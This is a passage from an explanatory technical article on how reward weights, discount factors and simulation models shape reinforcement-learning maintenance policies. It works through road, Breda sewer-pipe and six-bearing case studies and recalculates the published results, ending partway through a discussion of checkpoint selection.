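# Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning with Service-Level Indicators, and How Badly Weighted Rewards Produce Illogical Policies

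## How a reward function turns service targets into behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many trials it shifts towards the decisions that bring the largest total reward. The reward function is the rule, written by a person, that produces this number. Reward design is writing that rule so that decisions that earn a high total also produce the result the person wanted.

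Operators of roads, pipes and data centres usually state their goals as service levels. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, defines the common terms. A service-level indicator is a measurement of how good the service is, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service-level target, which Google calls an objective, is the value the indicator must reach, such as 99% of calls finishing in under 100 milliseconds. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract that attaches consequences to the target, such as a rebate when the operator misses it.

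Even before learning starts, an indicator may not measure what the operator wants. The response time that matters is the user's, but the operator may only be able to measure it at the server. An average can also hide changes in slow requests. In an example from Google, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take twenty times as long. The response times of these slow requests change considerably over a day while the average stays level, so a reward based on the average would stay level too.

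### States, actions and the discounted sum

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

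*COOL-MC* (2026) has a small example with three bridges. The state includes the condition of each bridge on the US inspection scale, where 9 is excellent. Every year the agent picks one of four actions for each bridge: nothing (cost 0), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). A bridge that gets no work either stays at its level or drops one level that year, with fixed probabilities. The agent earns a reward for each year the network survives, minus an amount that grows with that year's maintenance cost.

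A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of the discounted sum

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

and a policy that reaches the maximum is an optimal policy of that reward.

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, forever. Then the return satisfies $G = 1 + \gamma G$, so $G = 1/(1-\gamma)$. This equals the total reward from ten undiscounted steps when $\gamma = 0.9$, and from a hundred when $\gamma = 0.99$. People therefore use $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a planning horizon, but it is only a rough one, since at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away still keeps about 35% of its value. The horizon in real time also depends on the length of a step. A hundred steps is a century for a bridge planner who decides once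 a year, and under two minutes for a controller that acts every second.

A planning period can end before discounting makes later rewards negligible. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Predictive Maintenance Planning of Road Assets*, Latifi, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues (2021) planned twenty years of road repairs with $\gamma = 0.99$. Rewards in the last year keep about 83% of their weight, so the end date, rather than discounting, limits how far ahead the agent looks. Nothing that happens to the road in year 21 affects the total reward.

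### Cost, condition and performance

Rewards in this field draw on three kinds of quantity: cost (the money spent), condition (the physical state of the asset) and performance (the service users receive). Performance is often left out, possibly because cost is easy to count and engineers have been inspecting condition for decades.

In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *National Performance Management Measures* (2016) separates measures of condition from measures of performance. One set covers the share of pavements and bridges in Good or Poor condition, and another covers congestion and the reliability of travel times. A bridge's class depends on the lowest inspection rating among its deck, superstructure and substructure, regardless of traffic. A lowest rating of 7 or more is Good, and 4 or less is Poor.

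A bridge can be sound and still serve people badly. The federal inventory used to class such bridges as "functionally obsolete", which the Federal Highway Administration's *Tables of Frequently Requested NBI Information* defines by deck geometry, clearances and the alignment of the approach road. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bridge might fall into this class because it carries more traffic than its builders planned for. A "structurally deficient" bridge, by contrast, has a component that needs rehabilitation, but Arizona's transport department stresses that it isn't necessarily unsafe, and on a quiet road it may delay nobody.

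FHWA stopped tracking functional obsolescence with the 2016 data and refers users to the Good, Fair and Poor ratings instead. A reward based on those ratings measures only a bridge's condition. Restoring a bridge that carries 200 vehicles a day then earns the same reward as restoring one that carries 80,000, unless the designer weights the reward by traffic.

### The common forms of reward

Write $c_t$ for cost, $q_t$ for condition and $p_t$ for performance at step $t$. The simplest reward is a weighted sum:

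$$r_t = -w_c\,c_t + w_q\,q_t + w_p\,p_t .$$

Some planners divide by cost instead of subtracting it as this formula does. *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* (2025) rewards the improvement in condition per unit of cost. This ratio is biased towards cheap work. A surface seal that costs 1 and adds 2 points of condition scores 2, while an overlay that costs 10 and adds 15 points scores only 1.5, even though it leaves the road in far better condition. The method guards against this bias with a second stage that distributes the yearly budget to maximise the whole network's level of service.

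A target can enter as a penalty. With an indicator $g_t$, a target $\tau$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

$$r_t = -c_t - P\,\mathbb{1}[g_t < \tau] .$$

A penalty's shape can be chosen separately from its size. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (2026) compares three shapes for the penalty on wear. For a machine that fails completely at wear level 5, a linear penalty runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a quadratic penalty runs 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The third adds 10 to the linear penalty at complete failure, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 15. Under this third shape, an agent has little reason to hurry until the machine is close to failing. Designers can also penalise a warning sign instead of the failure itself. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems from operations research, applies a penalty when a compressor's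 time since last maintenance exceeds its mean time to failure.

The mirror image is a bonus for meeting the target:

$$r_t = -c_t + B\,\mathbb{1}[g_t \ge \tau] .$$

Since every step either meets the target or misses it, a bonus of $B$ for each step that meets the target equals a constant reward of $B$ per step minus a penalty of $B$ for each miss. If the number of steps is fixed, the constant adds the same total to every policy, so the bonus and the penalty have the same optimal policies. If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, the optimal policies can differ, because the bonus encourages it to prolong the episode and the penalty encourages it to end early.

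The last form takes the target out of the sum and makes it a constraint:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_t \ge \tau \ \text{for every } t .$$

van Remmerden, Kenter and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization*, use a goal of this type for quay walls in Amsterdam: minimise cost while the probability of collapse stays under a threshold. Public law has the same structure. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a state at most 5% of its Interstate lane-miles in Poor condition (Alaska gets 10%) and at most 10% of bridge deck area on structurally deficient bridges, and a state that stays outside these limits has to direct part of its federal road money to the problem. Under a penalty, a large enough saving can justify missing the target. Under a constraint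 no saving can. In practice many algorithms turn the constraint back into a penalty whose weight, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it complies.

### Weights are exchange rates

If a reward function subtracts 25 for a repair and 5,000 for a failure, one failure counts the same as 200 repairs, even if nobody intended that ratio. A repair then increases the expected reward when it lowers the chance of an immediate failure by more than half a percentage point, because $25/5{,}000 = 0.005$. An operator may find this threshold easier to judge than the number 5,000.

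Only the ratio counts. Multiply both charges by ten and the optimal policy stays where it is.

Delay changes the rate, though. If the failure that a repair prevents lies ten steps ahead, its penalty is multiplied by $\gamma^{10}$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the penalty counts as roughly 1,740, or 70 repairs. Below $\gamma \approx 0.59$ it counts for less than one repair, and the agent will let the failure happen. A discount factor chosen to make training stable can therefore undo a carefully chosen penalty.

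Differences in units can distort a reward in a similar way, but less visibly. Latifi and colleagues combine two measures of road condition, with weights of 0.55 for roughness and 0.45 for rut depth. The limits for Good and Poor are 95 and 170 on the roughness index, and 0.20 and 0.40 inches for ruts. In those raw units, a slide from the Good limit to the Poor limit would move the roughness term about 450 times as far as the rutting term, despite the similar weights. Rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 1 removes this imbalance but introduces another hidden choice, because the best and worst roads in the data now help determine how much roughness counts relative to rutting.

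### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add a term to a reward to speed up learning, such as a small reward for progress towards a distant goal, but this can produce unintended behaviour. In a set of university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because part of every lap took it towards the goal and earned a reward.

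Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add to the reward for each step

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

The optimal policies remain the same. To see why, add up the extra rewards along any path. Each state's potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything between the ends cancels:

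$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) .$$

If $\gamma < 1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero as $T$ grows. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent's actions can't change. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds the condition that the term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. Designers usually ensure this by setting the potential of final states to zero.

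The second half of the theorem, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full, is that if an added term does not have this form, there are transition probabilities and a reward for which no optimal policy of the altered problem is optimal in the original one. Bahrpeyma points out that a term of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment, but it lacks a guarantee that covers all environments.

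For a bridge, the condition rating could serve as the potential. Ignoring discounting, a repair that raises the rating from 5 to 8 earns an extra 3, and the agent loses that 3 as the rating falls back to 5. A flat bonus of 3 per repair, with no penalty for decay, would instead reward the agent for repeatedly letting bridges deteriorate and then repairing them, much as the bicycle agent was rewarded for riding in circles.

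Applied papers use the term "reward shaping" much more loosely. Bahrpeyma uses it only for a term that a designer adds to a task reward while still judging the result by the task reward alone. van Remmerden and colleagues use it for combining collapse risk and cost into one number, and other authors use it for any change of weights. Raising a failure penalty from 500 to 5,000 generally doesn't amount to adding a difference of potentials, so it can change the optimal policy, which is usually the purpose. Adding a difference of potentials can help a slow learner find the optimal policy, but it can't correct a reward whose optimal policy is bad.

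### Three sources of an illogical policy

An illogical policy is one whose actions plainly conflict with the service the operator wants, such as letting every machine fail. Such a policy may be the one that maximises the reward. Alternatively, the learner may have stopped short of the best policy, or it may have trained in a model that misrepresents the real roads or machines.

Computing the optimal policy of the reward separates the first source from the second. In a small problem one can do this exactly. The optimal value $V(s)$ of each state satisfies

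$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big] ,$$

and starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side again and again leads to the solution when $\gamma < 1$. Three bridges with ratings from 0 to 9 have 1,000 combinations of condition, and four actions per bridge make 64 joint actions, which is little work for a laptop. If the exact policy also neglects the bridges, more training won't help and the designer has to change the reward. If the exact policy is sensible, the learner is at fault. In larger problems a simple rule, such as "repair at rating 5", gives a partial test. When the rule earns more reward than the trained policy, the learner has missed something. When it earns less and yet serves people better, suspicion falls on the reward.

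Neither test exposes a wrong model, since both rely on it. For that one needs observations from the real asset.

The road study by Latifi and colleagues involves all three sources. They tried two learning algorithms, DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. They found PPO's plans "more accurate and logical", which points to the learner. Their model of the road was a neural network trained on inspection records, some of which showed untreated roads getting smoother with time. They corrected these entries, which would otherwise have made doing nothing look like a treatment. The reward contains no term for whether a road is in Good, Fair or Poor condition, and their closing advice is to give different service levels different values.

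The final plan is still odd in that it puts asphalt overlays on 77% of the road segments in 2039 and 77% in 2040, so at least 54% get a new overlay two years running. The reward could be responsible, because it discounts costs by 4% a year, which makes late spending count for less than half as much as spending at the start. PPO could also have stopped short of the best plan, since a training curve that levels off after 7,000 rounds shows only that the learner stopped improving. Or the neural network could overestimate the benefit of a second overlay on a fresh surface, a case that is probably rare in the records. Solving a coarser version of the problem exactly would help to decide between the first two explanations, while testing the third requires measurements from roads that crews resurfaced twice in quick succession.

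## Sewer pipes in Breda: repair, replacement and failure costs in one reward

The odd plan in the road study could have come from the reward, the learner or the model of the road. A study of sewer pipes in the Dutch city of Breda helps distinguish these explanations. In *Maintenance Strategies for Sewer Pipes with Multi-State Degradation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jimenez-Roa, Simão and colleagues (2024) trained two agents with the same reward and algorithm but different models of how pipes deteriorate. One agent learned to repair pipes regularly, while the other never repaired any.

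Breda has 25,727 sewer pipes totalling 1,052 km. Inspectors grade pipe damage from 1 to 5 and occasionally record a pipe that no longer functions. The researchers fitted their deterioration models to the records for concrete pipes that carry waste water or mixed flows, which make up about 37% of the network. The agents managed one simulated pipe of this kind, 40 metres long and 200 millimetres in diameter.

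### The pipe and its prices

The simulation divides the pipe into 40 one-metre segments. Each segment has one of six severity levels, from 1 (pristine) to 5 (worst), and then F (functional failure). The segments deteriorate independently, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

Every half-year, the agent chooses to do nothing, repair the pipe or replace it. A repair returns all segments at levels 3, 4 and 5 to level 2, but doesn't change segments that are at levels 1 or 2 or have failed. Replacement resets the pipe's age to zero and, according to the paper, puts all 40 segments at level 1. An episode lasts 50 years, or 100 decisions. The discount factor is 0.995 per half-year, so a cost in the last year keeps about 61% of its weight. As in the road study, the end of the episode limits how far ahead the agent plans more than discounting does.

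The reward for each half-year is

$$r = -\,\frac{C_M + C_R + C_F}{136{,}000} ,$$

where $C_M$, $C_R$ and $C_F$ are the costs of repair, replacement and failure in euros, each zero when the event doesn't occur. A repair costs a fixed 500 euros plus 500 for each segment at level 3, 700 for each at level 4 and 900 for each at level 5. The price of a replacement depends on the pipe's diameter $D$ in millimetres and its length $L$ in metres:

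$$C_R = (450 + 0.66D + 0.0008D^2)\,L = (450 + 132 + 32) \times 40 = 24{,}560 .$$

A failure costs 100,000 euros, and the agent must then replace the pipe, which brings the total to 124,560 euros. The divisor is the failure penalty plus the cost of repairing 40 segments at level 5, $100{,}000 + 40 \times 900$. It keeps the rewards small, which tends to help training, and it doesn't change the optimal policy because it scales all rewards equally.

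The 2024 paper prints the repair formula differently, multiplying the price per segment by the *share* of segments at each level, although the divisor assumes a count of 40. The study later became a chapter of Jimenez Roa's doctoral thesis, *Reliability and Maintenance for Engineering Systems* (2024). That chapter, *Maintenance Strategies for Sewer Pipes with Multi-State Deterioration and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the number of segments.

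The recorded episodes are consistent with the thesis. On a new pipe, Agent-G (the agent that repairs) made a single repair for 2,000 euros, while a repair priced by shares could never cost more than 1,400. In another episode it spent 22,200 euros on repairs and nothing else, and the total reward was −0.2, which is −22,200/136,000 rounded to one decimal place. If repairs had been priced by shares, the total reward would have been close to zero.

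Repairing a pipe with four segments at level 3 costs 550 euros by shares and 2,500 by counts. Even the worst possible pipe costs only a seventeenth as much to repair as to replace by shares, while a pipe with 27 segments at level 5 is cheaper to replace by counts. The paper's formula, which uses shares, therefore makes an agent that never repairs seem even stranger than it is.

### Condition without a price

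The agent observes 13 numbers: the pipe's age, the share of segments at each of the six levels, and the probability of each level that its deterioration model predicts for that age. Six of these numbers describe the pipe's actual condition, but the reward includes nothing for good condition. If all 40 segments are at level 5, the agent still receives a reward of zero each half-year, the same as for a new pipe, as long as nobody works on the pipe and nothing fails.

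Severity affects the reward only by raising the cost of a repair. The agent therefore has a reason to make any repair early, and a reason to leave a badly worn pipe alone until it fails or needs replacing. In one episode, a simple maintenance rule did nothing to a new pipe for 50 years and earned the highest possible total reward, zero, even though some segments reached level 5. The researchers call this risky. It might also miss an operator's service-level target for pipe condition, but the reward has no term for that.

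### Two agents and three rules

A deterioration model assigns a rate $\lambda(t)$ to each move from one level to a worse one, where $t$ is the pipe's age. The researchers compared three forms:

$$\lambda_E = \epsilon, \qquad \lambda_G(t) = \alpha\beta e^{\beta t}, \qquad \lambda_W(t) = \frac{\rho}{\eta}\Big(\frac{t}{\eta}\Big)^{\rho-1} .$$

In the exponential model, the deterioration rate is constant, so an old segment at level 2 is no more likely to get worse than a young one. In the Gompertz and Weibull models, the rate can change with age. Agent-E trained in the exponential model and Agent-G in the Gompertz model, both with PPO for 5 million steps. The researchers then tested both agents in the Weibull model, where neither had trained.

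They also tested three rules. The condition-based rule repairs when 10% of segments are at level 4 or 5% are at level 5, and replaces a pipe when it fails or reaches 70 years. The scheduled rule repairs every ten years and replaces on failure, and the reactive rule only replaces on failure. The researchers chose plausible thresholds and did not tune them. The mean costs over an episode, in thousands of euros with standard deviations in brackets, were as follows.

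| Policy | New pipe | Pipe aged 25 | Pipe aged 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-G | 39.7 (66.2) | 78.7 (96.6) | 127.1 (128.3) |
| Agent-E | 51.3 (80.8) | 116.5 (97.7) | 156.8 (121.2) |
| Condition-based | 51.3 (107.2) | 112.3 (88.5) | 110.7 (86.6) |
| Scheduled | 42.5 (70.9) | 78.9 (96.4) | 159.8 (95.9) |
| Reactive | 48.6 (76.6) | 135.8 (86.5) | 165.7 (80.8) |

The standard deviations are large because one failure adds more than 100,000 euros to an episode. Each mean comes from 100 episodes, so its standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. A gap between two policies is worth taking seriously only if it is at least about twice the standard error of the gap.

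By that standard, no policy is clearly cheaper than another for the new pipe. Agent-G's lead of 11.6 over Agent-E has a standard error of 10.4. At age 25, Agent-G is clearly cheaper than Agent-E (a gap of 37.8 with a standard error of 13.7), the condition-based rule and the reactive rule, but not clearly cheaper than the ten-year schedule. At age 50, the condition-based rule has the lowest mean cost and is clearly cheaper than Agent-E and the other two rules. Its lead over Agent-G is not clear, and neither is Agent-G's lead over Agent-E.

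The researchers' conclusion that their agents surpass the rules is too strong. The results support only the claim that Agent-G is not clearly worse than the best policy at any age, whereas every other policy is clearly worse at some age. Even this claim applies to only one trained agent of each kind, because the standard deviations measure random variation in the simulated episodes, not in training.

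Agent-G also kept the pipe in better condition, although it received no reward for doing so. Starting from age 25, an average of 3.0% of the pipe's segments were at level 3 or worse, compared with 5.4% under the schedule that cost the same and 10.5% under Agent-E.

### Why Agent-E never repairs

Agent-E's share of repairs is 0.0% at all three starting ages, while Agent-G makes about 2 repairs in 50 years on a new pipe and between 4 and 5 on the older ones. Agent-E sometimes replaces pipes before they fail, so its policy isn't quite the reactive rule. But from a starting age of 25, its pipes still fail about 0.9 times per episode, compared with about 1.1 under the reactive rule. The figure for Agent-E follows from subtracting the replacement cost from its mean cost.

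The researchers explain that Agent-G was better prepared for the test because the Gompertz model resembles the Weibull model more closely than the exponential model does. A more specific answer can be calculated from their published parameters. The next table uses them to give the yearly chance that a segment of a 50-year-old pipe fails directly from each level. (The headings of the paper's two Weibull columns are evidently swapped, since a shape of 44 and a scale of 1.3 years would wear out every segment almost at once.) Chances below 0.001% are shown as 0.

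| Level | Exponential (trains Agent-E) | Gompertz (trains Agent-G) | Weibull (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.004% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.002% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.6% |

In the exponential model, only segments at level 2 fail. A repair moves segments from levels 3, 4 and 5 to level 2, so it makes failure more likely as well as costing money.

Never repairing is therefore optimal in this model. Removing the repairs from any policy, while keeping its replacements on the same dates, eliminates the repair costs and can only make failures rarer. This holds for any repair price and any failure penalty, so raising the penalty from 100,000 euros to 10 million would not have made repairs worthwhile and, if anything, would have made them less attractive.

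This answers most of the question about Agent-E. The weights aren't at fault, because Agent-G repaired regularly under the same reward. The learner didn't cause the absence of repairs either, since a perfect learner would also have made none. Jimenez Roa writes in the thesis that training such agents to behave as desired remains challenging, but here the training worked and the model was wrong. A policy that never repairs is therefore not enough to show that the reward is at fault, although in the next case, on six bearings, the costs themselves favour such a policy.

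The right decision is very different in the test model. A single segment at level 5 in a 50-year-old pipe has a 2.6% chance of failing within a year. Each failure costs 124,560 euros, so the expected loss over that year is about 3,200 euros. Repairing the segment costs 1,400 euros, so the repair pays for itself in roughly five months.

Agent-G's model is also wrong. It makes level 3 the most dangerous level at this age and levels 4 and 5 nearly harmless, which is implausible for concrete. The error did little damage because it still favours repair. An agent that repairs segments at level 3 to prevent wrongly predicted failures also stops them from reaching level 5, where the risk of failure is high in the test model. Agent-G's good results are therefore weaker evidence for the Gompertz model than they seem.

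Checking how well each model fits the inspection data would not have exposed the problem. The researchers measured the gap between each model's predictions and an estimate that assumes no particular formula. The exponential model did worst overall, with an error of 0.041 against 0.025 for Gompertz and 0.030 for Weibull, but for the failed state alone it did slightly better than Gompertz (0.009 against 0.012). These errors only measure how many segments are at each level at a given age, while a repair decision depends on which level the failed segments came from.

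Failures are rare in the records, so the data probably provide little information about which levels they start from, and a fitting procedure can then set some rates to zero and assign the risk to others. Jimenez-Roa, Tinga and colleagues (2024) studied the same network in a companion paper, *Comparing Homogeneous And Inhomogeneous Time Markov Chains For Modelling Degradation*. They preferred age-dependent rates, Gompertz in particular, but warned that these models can overfit. The Weibull model in the test comes from the same records, so it can't establish how real pipes fail either. For that, one would want the last inspected level of each pipe that failed. An easier check, before any training, is to list the failure rates by level and ask a sewer engineer whether worn segments should be safer than nearly new ones.

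A reward with a term for condition would have offered some protection. If the agent had received a fixed penalty every half-year for each segment at level 3 or worse, a large enough penalty would have made repairs worthwhile even in the exponential model. The agent would then have had a reason to repair that didn't depend on accurate estimates of rare failures. However, the designer would have had one more weight to choose.

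### A repair on a new pipe

Agent-G also acted oddly in one episode. Given a 50-year-old pipe, it replaced the pipe immediately, repaired the new one half a year later, and repaired it again when it was 26 years old. The episode cost 33,800 euros, including 9,200 euros for the two repairs, and no pipe failed.

Jimenez-Roa and colleagues suggest that parts of the new pipe were at levels 3 and 4. Faulty material or construction mistakes can cause such damage in new pipes, and the models include it through the probabilities of a segment's starting level. In the Weibull model, 4.4% of the segments in a new pipe start at levels 3 to 5, so a 40-metre pipe has 1.8 such segments on average and an 84% chance of at least one. Repairing two segments at level 3 costs 1,500 euros, so a repair at that point could be sensible.

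However, the paper also describes replacement as setting all 40 segments to level 1. If the simulation did that, there was almost certainly nothing to repair after six months, and Agent-G wasted the fixed 500-euro charge. The fault would then lie with the learner, since a useless repair lowers the reward and brings no benefit. The severity levels at that step would show which account is right.

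## Six bearings: a reward under which failure is cheaper than service

In the Breda study, a wrong model of the pipe made repairs look useless. The next case removes that source of error, because the simulation replays recorded wear and the agent sees exactly how much life each machine has left. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compared a planning algorithm with two reinforcement learners on the upkeep of six bearings. At four of the five failure penalties tested, one learner let all six bearings fail and had the lowest cost.

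### One crew and three charges

The bearings come from a public set of laboratory tests in which each bearing ran until it failed. *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* (2025) reports that the engineers loaded the bearings beyond their rated maximum so that each test would take only a few hours. The six lasted 515, 797, 871, 911, 1,637 and 2,803 steps of ten seconds each, or between 86 minutes and nearly eight hours.

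Each episode runs all six bearings at the same time for 8,000 steps. At each step, a single crew repairs one bearing or none. A repair takes one step and makes the bearing as good as new, after which it wears out exactly as before. A bearing that fails stays out of service until the episode ends. In a second version, the lifetime after a repair is random. The results were broadly similar, so the figures below are from the first version.

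The cost of a step is

$$c_t = N_{\text{working}} + 25\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{repair}] + c_f\,N_{\text{newly failed}} ,$$

and the reward is $-c_t$. Each working bearing costs 1 per step to run, while a bearing that has failed or is under repair costs nothing to run. Lee and colleagues tried failure penalties $c_f$ of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000.

The planner uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the lowest-cost sequence of actions that avoids failure over the next 20 steps. It carries out the first action, then plans again. It assigns any failure an infinite cost, so the size of $c_f$ doesn't affect it. A simple threshold rule repairs a bearing that has less than a quarter of its life left. The two learners are DQN and PPO, the algorithms from the road study, with a discount factor of 0.99 and three training runs each. The table gives the mean cost of an episode, with the mean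 number of failures in brackets.

| Policy | $c_f=100$ | $c_f=500$ | $c_f=1{,}000$ | $c_f=5{,}000$ | $c_f=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) |
| Threshold rule | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) |
| DQN | 8,134 (6.0) | 10,534 (6.0) | 13,534 (6.0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 66,856 (5.7) |
| PPO | 15,918 (5.2) | 32,973 (3.4) | 25,330 (5.1) | 47,427 (2.6) | 54,780 (1.2) |

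At penalties up to 5,000, DQN has the lowest cost of any policy in the table, but it leaves the operator with no working bearings for the last 65% of the episode.

### The break-even penalty

The calculations from here on are derived from the paper's figures and are not results that Lee and colleagues report.

The six lifetimes add up to 7,534 steps. A policy that never repairs anything therefore pays 7,534 in running costs plus six penalties:

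$$C_{\text{never}} = 7{,}534 + 6\,c_f .$$

This gives 8,134, 10,534, 13,534 and 37,534 for the four lower penalties, which exactly match DQN's costs. DQN made no repairs in these settings.

Keeping six bearings running for 8,000 steps costs 48,000. A repair adds 25 but saves the running cost of 1 for that step, so it adds a net 24. The planner's total fits 49 repairs, since $48{,}000 + 49 \times 24 = 49{,}176$. The two policies cost the same when

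$$7{,}534 + 6\,c_f = 49{,}176, \qquad c_f \approx 6{,}940 .$$

The planner spends 41,642 more than the never-repair policy's running costs, but only 1,176 of that goes on repairs. The other 40,466, or 97% of the apparent cost of reliability, is the charge for running bearings that would otherwise have failed.

The same calculation applies to each bearing separately. A bearing with lifetime $L$ that needs $k$ repairs to last the whole episode is worth keeping when the penalty exceeds $8{,}000 - L + 24k$. For the longest-lived bearing, which needs two repairs, this threshold is $5{,}197 + 48 = 5{,}245$. For the shortest-lived, which needs 15, it is $7{,}485 + 360 = 7{,}845$. The thresholds for the other four lie in between.

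All six thresholds are above 5,000. At the four lower penalties, letting every bearing fail therefore minimizes the undiscounted cost, and a perfect planner would do the same if failures were allowed. Lee and colleagues call DQN's policy "degenerate", which is true of it as maintenance, even though it is the correct solution to the cost formula.

The break-even penalty also depends on the length of the episode, because a bearing adds running costs only until it fails. Doubling the episode to 16,000 steps would raise the fleet's break-even to about 15,000, so never repairing would earn a higher return than repairing even at a penalty of 10,000. An operator who set the penalty according to how bad a failure is would have no reason to expect episode length to matter.

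At a net 24 per repair, the threshold rule's total cost of 231,336 implies 7,639 repairs, so the crew was busy at almost every step. The rule as described would need only about 65 repairs and would cost roughly 49,560, within 1% of the planner. Planning's large advantage over the rule therefore probably reflects a fault in how the rule was programmed.

### Does discounting hide the failures?

Lee and colleagues explain DQN's behaviour differently. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the planning horizon is about 100 steps, and even the shortest-lived bearing lasts 515 steps. They argue that discounting makes the penalty for such a distant failure negligible compared with the immediate cost of a repair. They call this a plausible heuristic explanation, not a proof.

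The argument holds for a new bearing, where a penalty of 10,000 counts as about 56 if it is 515 steps away and as practically nothing if it is 2,803 steps away. But the agent doesn't have to decide while the bearing is new. It sees the remaining life at every step and can wait until failure is imminent, when the penalty counts almost in full.

Repairing at the last moment subtracts 25 from the reward immediately and 1 per step from the next step on, for a discounted total of $0.99/(1-0.99) = 99$. Later repairs are so distant that they add almost nothing. The discounted loss from repairing is therefore about 124, while doing nothing incurs the full penalty. The optimal policy under the discounted reward lets bearings fail at a penalty of 100 and repairs them at 500 and above.

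Discounting therefore favours repair, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Without discounting, repair earns more reward than failure only when the penalty exceeds a break-even value of 5,245 to 7,845, depending on the bearing. Discounting lowers the break-even to 124 because it also removes most of a repaired bearing's later running costs from the return. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 brings it back up to between about 1,025 and 1,060. When Lee and colleagues tried this value with a penalty of 5,000, DQN still let all six bearings fail, although a perfect learner would have repaired them.

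*Safe Value Functions* (2021) supports this reading. It proves that a large enough finite penalty always makes the optimal policy avoid failure whenever that is possible. The penalty needed depends on the reward, the discount rate and the time between failure becoming unavoidable and actually happening. For a bearing that a crew can save until the last step, that time is very short, however long the bearing lasts. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that a penalty only approximates a strict ban on failure if the objective also rewards randomness in the agent's choices. PPO's training includes such a bonus, but with a weight of only 0.01.

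The explanation has more force for a variant of DQN that sees only whether a bearing is healthy, degrading, critical or failed. "Critical" covers the last quarter of a bearing's life, so this agent can't time a repair precisely. If it repairs $n$ steps before the failure, the break-even penalty becomes roughly

$$100 + \frac{24}{0.99^{\,n}} .$$

An agent that repairs a bearing as soon as it turns critical acts 129 steps early for the shortest-lived bearing and 701 steps early for the longest-lived. The break-even penalties are then about 190 and 28,000, so discounting can explain why this variant neglects the longest-lived bearing at every penalty in the study. The break-even penalty is below 350 for the four shortest-lived bearings, so the agent should still repair them at a penalty of 500.

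Lee and colleagues cite a study of wireless networks as independent evidence for the mismatch. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management*, Yang, Yang and Shen (2025) divided radio capacity among groups of users and found that raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the total reward from 10.5 to 15.7. Their reward increases with the data delivered at every step and subtracts a penalty for late packets, so an agent that looks further ahead counts more of the service it can provide. The road planner in *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* is also rewarded for the level of service. A $\gamma$ of 0.9 or 1 led to better roads after 20 years than smaller values did, although the roads improved more slowly at first. In the bearing problem, by contrast, an agent that looks further ahead mostly counts more running costs.

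For the same reason, average-reward learning, a remedy that Lee and colleagues suggest, would make matters worse. It drops discounting and maximises the mean reward per step over an unlimited future. A fleet of failed bearings incurs its six penalties once and nothing afterwards, so its long-run average reward is zero. A working fleet averages about −6 per step, so never repairing would be optimal at any finite penalty.

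### How the checkpoints were chosen

If the discounted reward favours repair at penalties of 500 and above, DQN's policies at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 still need an explanation. Part of the explanation is how Lee and colleagues chose the final policy. They saved a copy of the agent every 200 training episodes, tested each copy and kept the one with the lowest mean undiscounted cost. The results table also uses undiscounted cost.

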